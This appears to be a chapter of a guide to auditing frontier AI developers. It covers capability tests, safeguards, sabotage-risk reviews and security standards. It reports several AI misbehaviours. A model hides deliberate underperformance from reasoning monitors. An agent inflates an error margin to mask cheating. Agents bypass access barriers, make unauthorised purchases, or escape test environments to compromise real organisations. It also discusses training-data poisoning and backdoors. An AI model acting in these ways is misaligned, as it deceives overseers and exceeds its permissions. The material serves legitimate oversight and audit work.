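For the exploit condition, OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. An auditor who read only that the browser test succeeded after 29 hours would have wrongly concluded that Astra had beaten the public version's full protections in that time.

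Irregular, the outside security firm, also tested Astra, which solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the "elite" group. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser result, unless the two companies mean different things by "hardened". The auditor would need both definitions before relying on either test.

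### How hard the testers tried

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not draw out (elicit) the ability it has. OpenAI gave Astra web access, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could supervise but not offer ideas. This restriction fits the threshold's wording, which requires the model to work without human help, but it may understate the misuse threat because a skilled criminal could guide the model.

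The number of attempts is an easy criterion to set, and it greatly affects whether a test detects an ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier simulated network attack, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30 percent, a tester who made one attempt would have had a 70 percent chance of missing the ability. With five independent attempts, that chance falls to 17 percent, and with ten, to about 3 percent.

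### Judging the safeguards

Astra refused 91.5 percent of OpenAI's test attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test left out the filters and monitoring that surround the public model, so the full system should do better. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An auditor can repeat the test and confirm the 91.5 percent, but there is no published pass mark to compare it with.

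Any pass mark also has to account for attackers who try repeatedly. If a system blocks 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI uses a stricter measure in some of its tests, counting the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in a series. An auditor could adopt that measure and choose the length of the series based on the attacker the developer says it is defending against.

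The audit would therefore need separate conclusions on the rating and on the safeguards. There is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous enough to be rated Critical, but the claim that its safeguards are sufficient rests largely on OpenAI's judgement.

### The December 2026 cyber-range results

AISI later supplied evidence for the attack condition. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. This range has stronger security than its predecessors and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

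| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. Leaving that run out therefore doesn't hide a failure.

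These results bear directly on the attack condition. The models worked without human help and found routes that the designers had not planned. They also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which is reasonable evidence of novelty. Constantin reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is also consistent with OpenAI's ratings, which placed it one level lower.

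AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. The range had no active defenders, and a company whose staff watch for intruders might stop the same attack. A setup error also gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended. The sample is small, and 12 successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. These limits don't cast doubt on the Critical rating, because OpenAI's threshold doesn't require the model to beat live defenders or succeed every time. But an auditor could not use the results to conclude that Astra would break into a well-defended bank, or that its public version is unsafe.

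The range also shows how quickly a test can stop being useful as a criterion. AISI expected it to last much longer, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them. A criterion such as "the model fails AISI's hardest range" would have distinguished between OpenAI's models in December, but it cannot distinguish between future models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### Showing that a model has not reached a threshold

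One well-documented success can show that a model has an ability, but a failure may only show that the test was poor. A rating below the threshold therefore needs more scrutiny than one above it. The developer also has more to gain from a rating below the threshold, because it leads to lighter safeguards.

OpenAI's biology tests have numerical cut-offs, unlike its cyber threshold. In one test, the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. The score is higher when the model gave less probability to what actually happened, so lower is better. OpenAI set a cut-off of 9.40 using a statistical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Neither Astra, which scored 13.13, nor a "helpful-only" version with no training to refuse requests, which scored 12.58, reached the cut-off.

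An auditor could verify that result exactly, but its meaning is less certain because OpenAI calls the cut-off "indicative" and notes that viruses that infect bacteria are not directly relevant to the threat. A model might predict poorly how these viruses evolve and still help someone grow a human pathogen. The auditor should also ask how widely the 14 experts disagreed about the cut-off. If half of them would have put it at 13, the helpful-only model would have crossed the cut-off they preferred.

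A flaw in a biology test that OpenAI has since retired shows why auditors need to look at transcripts as well as scores. The model was given five candidate proteins and had to pick those that would bind to a target. Exactly one candidate was correct each time. This was meant to be hidden from the model, but some interim versions inferred it from the name of a variable in the test software. With that information, random guessing would presumably score 20 percent, two thirds of the way to OpenAI's cut-off of 30 percent, which was based on a survey of 20 experts. The released version of Astra scored zero on the test.

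The nonprofit SecureBio also tested Astra, which set a record of 57.8 percent on a virology test but scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on another biology benchmark, at 61.6 percent against 67.6. OpenAI reports these scores without cut-offs, so an auditor can use them as background but not to decide whether Astra crossed a threshold. OpenAI also puts biological and chemical abilities in one category, but a score for protein binding is no evidence about nerve agents, so an auditor who needs a finding on chemical weapons should check that some of the tests concern chemistry.

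Tests of whether models can automate AI research keep changing. OpenAI now measures whether a model can fix faults in the company's past experiments, speed up code for its chips, and improve the training of a small language model. It dropped older tests because models scored close to the maximum or because some of the problems turned out to be unsolvable. These reasons were sensible, but the changes leave an auditor without a long series of comparable scores. Tasks from inside the company are also hard for outsiders to repeat. The auditor could at least require the developer to run both the old and new tests on the same model before retiring the old one.

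The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that OpenAI uses to assess a threshold from "additional informational assessments". An auditor should check when OpenAI made that division, because the threshold would mean little if a company could move a test to the informational list after seeing a high score.

### Contaminated tests and deliberate underperformance

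A test is contaminated if the model has already seen the questions or answers in training. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different published flaw. OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, on which Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

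An auditor can turn this into a criterion that every question must be private or newer than the model's training data. Contamination in a capability test makes a model look more capable than it is, which usually leads to excessive caution, but in a safety test it makes the model look safer than it is. OpenAI guarded against this in one set of refusal tests by taking half of the hostile prompts from an attacking system that had not been used in Astra's training.

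Deliberate underperformance on a capability test, known as sandbagging, could keep a model's score below a threshold that the model has really reached. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so without being detected by monitors of its written reasoning. Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning. OpenAI did not report that Astra underperforms without such an instruction, but an auditor can no longer treat reasoning logs that show no sign of sandbagging as enough evidence that a low score is genuine.

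The auditor could compare the released model's performance with that of its helpful-only version and earlier versions, and ask the developer to explain any unexpected drop. Even if every comparison looks normal, judging whether the results reflect the model's full ability still depends partly on expert opinion. The audit report should state that limit next to any finding that a model is below a threshold.

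### Unintended behaviour

Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do, not what it can do. Each percentage below is the share of test runs in which the model misbehaved. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke failures, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
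| Causes an unintended outcome in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra did better throughout, but a comparison with an earlier model is a weak criterion. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets in more than half of the runs, so a model that did so in 40 percent would have counted as an improvement. Astra's result of zero is also limited evidence. OpenAI points out that the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult cyber tasks and cannot establish how Astra would treat other boundaries.

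OpenAI has some kind of pass mark. It now requires "blocking" alignment evaluations before staff can use Astra-class models, which means a bad enough result must stop the model's internal release. The auditor should ask for the written rule that defines such a result, check that it was written before the test, and find out whether it has ever stopped a release.

Instructions to the model can also supply a criterion. OpenAI tells its agents to get the user's approval before making certain purchases or sending certain messages. An auditor can count how often an agent spends money without the required approval, and each case is clearly a failure. Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3 percent of the relevant tests with the instructions in place. For a purchasing agent, a client might set the maximum acceptable rate at zero.

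Other behaviour is harder to classify. In METR's assessment of four companies in early 2026, one agent widened a margin of error to make a cheated result look plausible. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary, lists METR's reservations, including the lack of a standard way to interpret ambiguous behaviour. Two auditors could therefore read the same log and disagree about whether the model deceived anyone. They can reduce this problem by agreeing on definitions beforehand, labelling the same sample of logs independently, and publishing how often their labels matched.

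### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

Since no single test can show that a model won't act against its developer, Anthropic has written arguments that draw on many kinds of evidence. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions by the company's deployed models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published an internal review with the report, and METR reviewed the report externally.

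METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined that claim for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both inside and outside the company, and for future models within a stated scope. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other materials, which let METR judge whether the redactions hid anything that would change a reader's mind. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

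METR had no set threshold for "very low". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later Claude Opus 4.6, is organised around whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. An auditor could use both criteria and break them into narrower questions, such as whether evidence supports every major claim and whether the report addresses the most obvious objections. Skilled reviewers could still disagree about the answers, so these criteria are less reliable than a deadline or a failure rate.

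METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report twice because Anthropic revised the text, and it stated in each review which version it covered, 11 February or 3 March. It also promised to publish an update if later changes materially affected its opinion. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, METR again agreed that the risk was low. Its disagreements included concerns that Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested, which would weaken the alignment tests, and that some misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed.

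METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research and found the support inadequate. It then published an updated review that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. This is the best evidence that such reviews can do more than endorse the developer's conclusion. An auditor who repeats the exercise should also choose some of the records independently, because a well-written argument can omit evidence that would refute it.

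### Harm to users

There is no agreed criterion for how much emotional dependence a chatbot may encourage, or for how often it may respond badly to someone at risk of self-harm. The state laws and developers' capability thresholds don't provide one. An auditor therefore has to choose and defend a standard before reporting that a model "passed" on emotional dependence.

OpenAI simulates long conversations with difficult users and measures the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It runs separate tests, with stricter rules, for users under 18. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all of these areas. OpenAI also refers to a "safety bar" for the model's underlying behaviour, and the auditor should ask what number, if any, that bar represents.

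Measuring compliance per message can make a model look safer than it is over whole conversations. If 99 percent of a model's messages comply with the policy and violations occur independently, about 40 percent of conversations with 50 model messages will contain at least one violation. A user may also become dependent on the model without any violation, if every message is kind and the user gradually stops seeing friends. A criterion for this kind of harm should therefore cover whole conversations and, where users consent, what happens to those users over several weeks.

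The developer's policy is the easiest source of criteria. Under OpenAI's policy, its models "should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships", and with teenagers they should not present themselves as substitutes for real relationships. Clinicians could judge transcripts against those rules without knowing which model produced them. The auditor could also copy the method behind OpenAI's biology cut-offs and ask a panel of clinicians, before anyone sees the results, what failure rate they would consider unacceptable. AIUC-1's quarterly retesting would suit chatbots because developers change them often.

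HealthBench, a public test of health answers, is a less promising source of criteria because it scores the quality of an answer, and a chatbot could give excellent medical information to a user who has become dependent on it. OpenAI's adjustment for length is still worth using, because longer answers have more chances to earn points without being more useful.

A borrowed standard might require that a model never encourage self-harm in 500 simulated conversations. This is clear and testable, but a model that passes could still have a true failure rate of about 0.6 percent. At that rate, it would encourage self-harm in 72,000 of the 12 million support-seeking conversations that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025. An auditor who uses such a test should publish the number of conversations and the range of failure rates consistent with the result, and say who chose the pass mark.

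## Criteria for security

The criteria for auditing security are much older and more detailed than those for auditing a chatbot's effect on its users. Companies were having their information security certified long before frontier AI existed, and many auditors know how to check it. But most of these certificates don't specify which attackers the company should be able to stop. The EU code requires providers to specify this in their security goals, so an auditor checking such a goal needs more than a certificate.

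### Four things to protect

Model weights are the most concentrated target. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief with the weights needs only computing power and the model's basic design to run the model, and may be able to work out the design from the weights.

Training secrets are the methods that make a model better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a thief who obtained two years of improvements could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power. These secrets are harder to guard than weights because they are also in documents, chat messages and people's heads. A few lines of code or a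 glimpse of a screen can reveal one.

Customer data includes what people type into a model, the files they upload and their account records. Ordinary security certificates suit this kind of data best, since business customers have long asked online services for proof that their data is safe.

Training and deployment have integrity if nobody has secretly changed the data, the model or the software that runs it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted coding model might write insecure code only when its input contains a trigger phrase. An attacker may not need to break into the company. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's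 safeguards.

Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Suppose 250 documents in a training set of a billion are poisoned. A reviewer who read a million documents chosen at random would have about a 22 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, and would still have to recognise it.

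An auditor should report separately on each of these four assets, because a developer could prevent any theft of its weights and still train its next model on poisoned text.

### ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for information security management systems. A company first decides which of its activities the system will cover. It then assesses the risks to information in that area, chooses controls to reduce them, and checks its choices against the 93 controls in an annex to the 2022 edition. In a "statement of applicability", it lists the controls it uses and the ones it leaves out, with reasons. An outside certifier examines the documents, checks that the system is running, and returns every year during the certificate's three-year life.

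As with other management-system standards, the company decides how much risk to accept. If the responsible executive has formally accepted the risk that a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights, the certifier would normally have no grounds to refuse a certificate.

The certificate is short and usually gives the scope and the version of the statement of applicability. The auditor should ask for the full statement and the risk assessment behind it, because two companies with identical certificates may have left out different controls. The auditor should also check whether the risk assessment mentions theft by a state, since its omission would be more informative than the certificate.

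### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion, a description of the company's system and, usually, the company's commitments to customers. The accountant assesses the company's controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria. The security criteria are compulsory, while those for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional.

In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose a company's rule is to close the accounts of departing staff within 24 hours. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the accountant checks that the rule and the process exist. For a Type 2 report on January to June, the accountant might check the accounts of 40 people who left and find that the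 company closed 38 of them on time.

A Type 2 report includes those test results, and a frontier auditor should read them as well as the opinion, because an accountant can give a favourable opinion despite a few failures. If one of the two late accounts belonged to an engineer with access to the weights, the frontier auditor might see that failure as serious.

The description of the system also shows whether the report covers controls run by the company's suppliers. Under the "carve-out" method, the report leaves these out, including physical security at a cloud provider's data centers. The auditor then needs the supplier's own report, and has to check that it covers the same dates and the services the company uses. If neither report covers the building where the developer stores its weights, nobody has audited the physical security there.

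### NIST's framework and control catalogue

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework lists desirable security outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A company uses these outcomes to write a "current profile" of what it achieves and a "target profile" of what it wants to achieve. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework. If a developer claims to follow the framework, the auditor has almost nothing to test until the developer hands over its target profile.

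According to RAND, general frameworks have moved from fixed security levels towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. This flexibility is reasonable when a company is mainly protecting its own money, but companies can reach very different conclusions about what good security requires, and the public would suffer part of the harm if a dangerous model were stolen.

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls and enhancements, many with blanks for the user to fill in. One reads "Enforce dual authorization for", followed by a blank for the actions that need two people's approval. A developer that wrote "deleting the backup archive" there would satisfy the control without protecting its weights from a single dishonest employee. The auditor therefore has to check how the developer filled in each blank before testing anything.

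An overlay is a set of ready-made choices and extra guidance for one kind of system. NIST has been planning overlays for AI since 2025. They would be an obvious source of audit criteria, but they are not ready. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. NIST renamed the project after an executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so an auditor may find the same work under either name.

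NIST's outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers predictive AI, so it is of little use for a frontier audit. The planned overlays for AI agents and AI developers are more relevant. For developers, NIST (2025) intends, "resources pending", to connect SP 800-53 to its guidance on secure AI software and its draft guidance on misuse. The finished overlays would still be optional, because NIST says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them.

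NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Mondaq's *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity* explains that the overlays are meant to complement the profile with implementation guidance. The profile was open for comment in early 2026. An auditor should check for a later version before citing it and not describe any of these drafts as an established standard.

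### RAND's five security levels

RAND based its security levels on five groups of attackers, defined by their resources. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including password theft, bribery and armed break-ins, and experts scored how feasible each method was for each group, from 1 to 5. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method that the defence blocks. For example, eight methods were probably infeasible for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so defences against those methods appear only at the top two levels.

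| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples from RAND's list of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login; a log of access |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
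| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight layers |

The levels are cumulative, so a developer that claims SL3 must also meet all the requirements of SL1 and SL2. They are separate from the AI Assurance Levels, which describe how thoroughly an auditor works. An auditor could do a light AAL-1 check of an SL4 claim, but it would provide little assurance.

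RAND notes that SL2 does not cover insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Readers who know that a developer aims for SL2 therefore know that a dishonest engineer might succeed in an attack, which they could not judge from an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate alone.

RAND also warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. If a developer protects 99 servers perfectly but an engineer has left a copy of the weights on an unprotected hundredth, a thief can take that copy. An auditor who reported only that 99 percent of servers passed would hide the failure that exposed the weights.

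The levels are not a finished standard. RAND calls its lists of measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some experts wanted the number of people with access to the weights to be in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

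Nobody can directly observe that a system "can likely thwart" a criminal syndicate. An auditor could more defensibly report, for example, that all the SL3 measures were in place on 30 June and that an outside team of six failed to obtain the weights in 60 days. SL3 calls for attacks by an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. The auditor can check the team's budget and access as well as whether it obtained the weights.

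The feasibility scores date from 2024, and AI has since made attackers more capable. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models would increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. A small group with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke through AISI's hardest range, may be able to use methods that RAND's experts thought only a larger organisation could manage. An auditor should ask the developer to rescore the attacks with current models in mind.

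A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, estimates that frontier companies' security is broadly equivalent to SL3. No published audit confirms this outside estimate. METR's model framework, the *Safety Security Framework*, requires at least the SL3 security goals, and more for riskier models. If the estimate is right, the companies meet that minimum but cannot credibly claim to withstand attacks by a determined state.

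### Turning the highest level into requirements

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, wants developers to be able to achieve it by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, US developers should be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. It describes the attacker in unusual detail, as the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, work for years and have a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard acknowledges security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI among its contributors, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

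The draft puts model development on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves", each of which is in a single building and runs only tested and signed code. At least two authorised people must be present in the secure areas, where wireless devices are banned. The developer repeats background checks on staff with the highest clearance every 13 months.

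Thiergart and colleagues wrote these requirements as an overlay on SP 800-53, partly so that organisations already using the catalogue could adopt them easily. They specified some of the details the catalogue leaves open, but not all. For dual authorisation, for example, the developer still chooses which actions need two people's approval, though one of the two must have the highest clearance for any operation on the weights.

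The enclaves also have a physical limit on how fast data can leave. A thief would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes of model weights at one megabyte per second, and more than six years at ten kilobytes per second. The draft gives no figure for the limit, so the auditor has to do this calculation with the developer's numbers, and should allow for a thief who compresses the weights. Compressing them to a quarter of their size would cut the six years to about 19 months.

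Such a limit does little to protect training secrets, because a 100-kilobyte file describing a new training method would get out in ten seconds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore propose five levels for secrets, which a developer would add to its protection for weights. They identify 44 ways to obtain secrets, and their central principle is compartmentalisation, which means limiting the information each person and system has. At the top levels, the developer might have to restrict researchers' travel, remote work and conversations. A developer could reasonably choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for secrets, so an auditor should never accept a single "security level" for the whole company.

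Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues say they are unsure whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data. They also found that current commercial AI chips fall short of the draft's requirements.

An auditor could not fairly fail a developer in 2026 for not meeting this draft. But if a developer claims to be preparing for SL5, the auditor can check whether it has begun the parts that take a long time. For example, chip makers need to know the security requirements while they are still designing a chip, so the auditor could ask to see the developer's dated correspondence with them.

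### How the sources compare

The table gives a rough reading of what each source contributes. "If chosen" means that the company decides whether the control or risk applies.

| Threat | ISO/IEC 27001 | SOC 2 | NIST framework and SP 800-53 | RAND's weight levels | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Staff screening and access controls, if chosen | Criteria for access and monitoring | Insider-threat programme and two-person approval, if chosen | Named attacker from SL3 | Five clearance tiers; two-person rules |
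| State attackers | Only if the company's risk assessment includes them | Only if the company's own risk assessment includes them | Strong controls available; no required attacker | SL4 and SL5 | Defined by skill, time and budget |
| Hardware | General protection of equipment | Mainly physical access | Controls for tampering and electromagnetic leaks, if chosen | Hardware limits and protected computing from SL4 | Detailed requirements for AI chips |
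| Suppliers | Supplier agreements and monitoring, if chosen | Vendor management; the report may leave out a supplier's controls | A whole family of controls | Vendor reviews from SL2, stricter at SL3 | Inventory, testing and inspection |
| Tampering with training | General integrity controls only | General change controls; processing integrity optional | General integrity controls; AI overlays unfinished | Outside the scope | Isolates and screens outside data; detection unsolved |
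| AI agents inside the network | No dedicated control | No dedicated criterion | General access controls; agent overlays planned | Not a named attacker | Named as a threat; dedicated measures left for later |

Existing security criteria are thinnest for tampering with training and for AI agents. Banerjee and Aarne found no framework for integrity comparable to RAND's for theft, and recommended that NIST write voluntary guidance. Until it does, an auditor can check narrower matters, such as whether the developer recorded where its training data came from and who could change it afterwards. Passing that check would show that the developer can trace its data, but not that nobody has tampered with it.

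Auditors can extend the existing access controls to AI agents by counting each agent as a user. They would then ask for each agent's permissions and logs, and the name of the person responsible for it. A review limited to employees' accounts would have missed the OpenAI agents on the unauthorised message board.

Supplier and agent risks can also combine. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models left test environments and compromised real organisations. The Record reported that Anthropic traced the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, its outside evaluation partner, that left the machines running Claude with internet access. An ordinary supplier review might confirm that Irregular had signed a contract and protected Anthropic's data, but the auditor would also have needed to ask which company was responsible for blocking internet access and whether anyone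 had tested the block.

### Which certificates developers hold

By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were both advertising ISO/IEC 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type 2 reports. Anthropic was also certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. OpenAI said its SOC 2 report covered its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. Google had ISO/IEC 27001 certification and SOC 2 reports for Google Cloud, but these don't necessarily cover Google DeepMind's research systems.

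The certificates covered the products that customers bought and were useful evidence for those customers, but they don't show that anyone examined the training systems or every server that stores unreleased weights. The auditor should ask for the current documents, since certificates expire and a SOC 2 report covers a fixed period. Companies usually share full SOC 2 reports only under a confidentiality agreement.

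An invented scope statement might read: "The information security management system supporting the operation of the company's API and enterprise chat products from its San Francisco office." This scope leaves out research, training, the London office and the data centre where the company keeps experimental models. A competent certifier could find nothing wrong within that scope even if a thief could take an unreleased model from the data centre.

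The statement also leaves unclear whether shared systems are in scope. If researchers and product engineers log in through the same identity service, that service is probably in scope, although the research servers behind it are not. The auditor should draw the boundary on a diagram of the company's systems and mark every connection that crosses it. ISO/IEC 27001 partly supports this, because it requires a company to consider its dependencies on other organisations when it sets the scope.

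### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, a startup called Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party business software. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to find and report security flaws. It sells AI security tools, so it had a commercial interest in a dramatic result. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Cathedral as linked to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group.

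凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on The Washington Post, gives a fuller account. Cathedral's draft report said the agents found the route in less than 12 hours, using flaws in software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached data including meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced AI models.

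Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic user account records. It said the researchers did not reach customers' messages to its models, the models' answers, its AI systems' code or any weights. It also said Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software, without success. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access that day.

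The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Cathedral argued that weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not truthfully disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible.

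Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. Stamos said that connections to outside software are difficult for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

An auditor's conclusion would depend heavily on the scope:

| Subject of the audit | What the intrusion would mean |
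|---|---|
| Model weights | No breach, on Anthropic's account |
| Training secrets | Possibly a breach, depending on what the Slack messages contained |
| Customer data | Some contact and account records exposed; no conversations, on Anthropic's account |
| Integrity of training | No reported tampering, but the auditor would need to check more than code and weights |
| Business systems | A clear breach |

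The training secrets matter most here because the companies' public statements do not establish whether any were leaked. The harm was probably small if the Slack messages were about a launch date, but if they explained how to train a better model, the intruders could have learned something valuable without accessing the weights. An auditor would need to read the messages or have a cleared specialist read them.

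A certificate limited to Anthropic's commercial service could have remained accurate even while an employee's salary details were exposed. The auditor should therefore include outside software that can read internal messages or log in to more sensitive systems, even if the vendor runs it and the certificate excludes it. The speed of monitoring alerts is also worth testing. If the agents entered at 9 a.m. and the first alert came at 5 p.m., they had eight hours to copy data before anyone could have reacted.

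### Reusable evidence or ordinary diligence

Existing standards save the auditor a lot of work. Many people know how to examine passwords, software updates and access records, and SOC 2 reports share a familiar structure, so readers can compare them across companies. Desai points out that the assurance profession has spent decades developing rules for competence, independence and quality checks. Writing new criteria for every control would take months and produce results that nobody could compare.

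Ordinary controls also stop real attacks. RAND describes how a breach at the password company LastPass began with a software flaw on an employee's computer, even though a fix had been available for more than two years. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run security foundations are important. Its security levels also reuse older standards, including a NIST standard for contractors at SL3 and the US government's strictest cloud security baseline at SL4. It would therefore be a mistake for an auditor to look only at defenses against spies and skip software updates.

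The opposing argument is that these standards certify only ordinary diligence, which is not enough to protect a frontier model from theft. A company can choose a narrow scope, accept a large risk and still get its certificate. Customers may then assume the certificate covers systems that nobody examined. Brundage and colleagues raise the related concern that frontier audits could become a checkbox exercise.

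The people who write a certification scheme can also weaken it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They expected an industry-led certificate for AI to provide only medium-low security, because its designers might set lenient requirements to attract members. They expected government-enforced standards to set the highest bar but impose the greatest burden. These ratings are judgements about hypothetical schemes, but the incentive to set lenient requirements is plausible.

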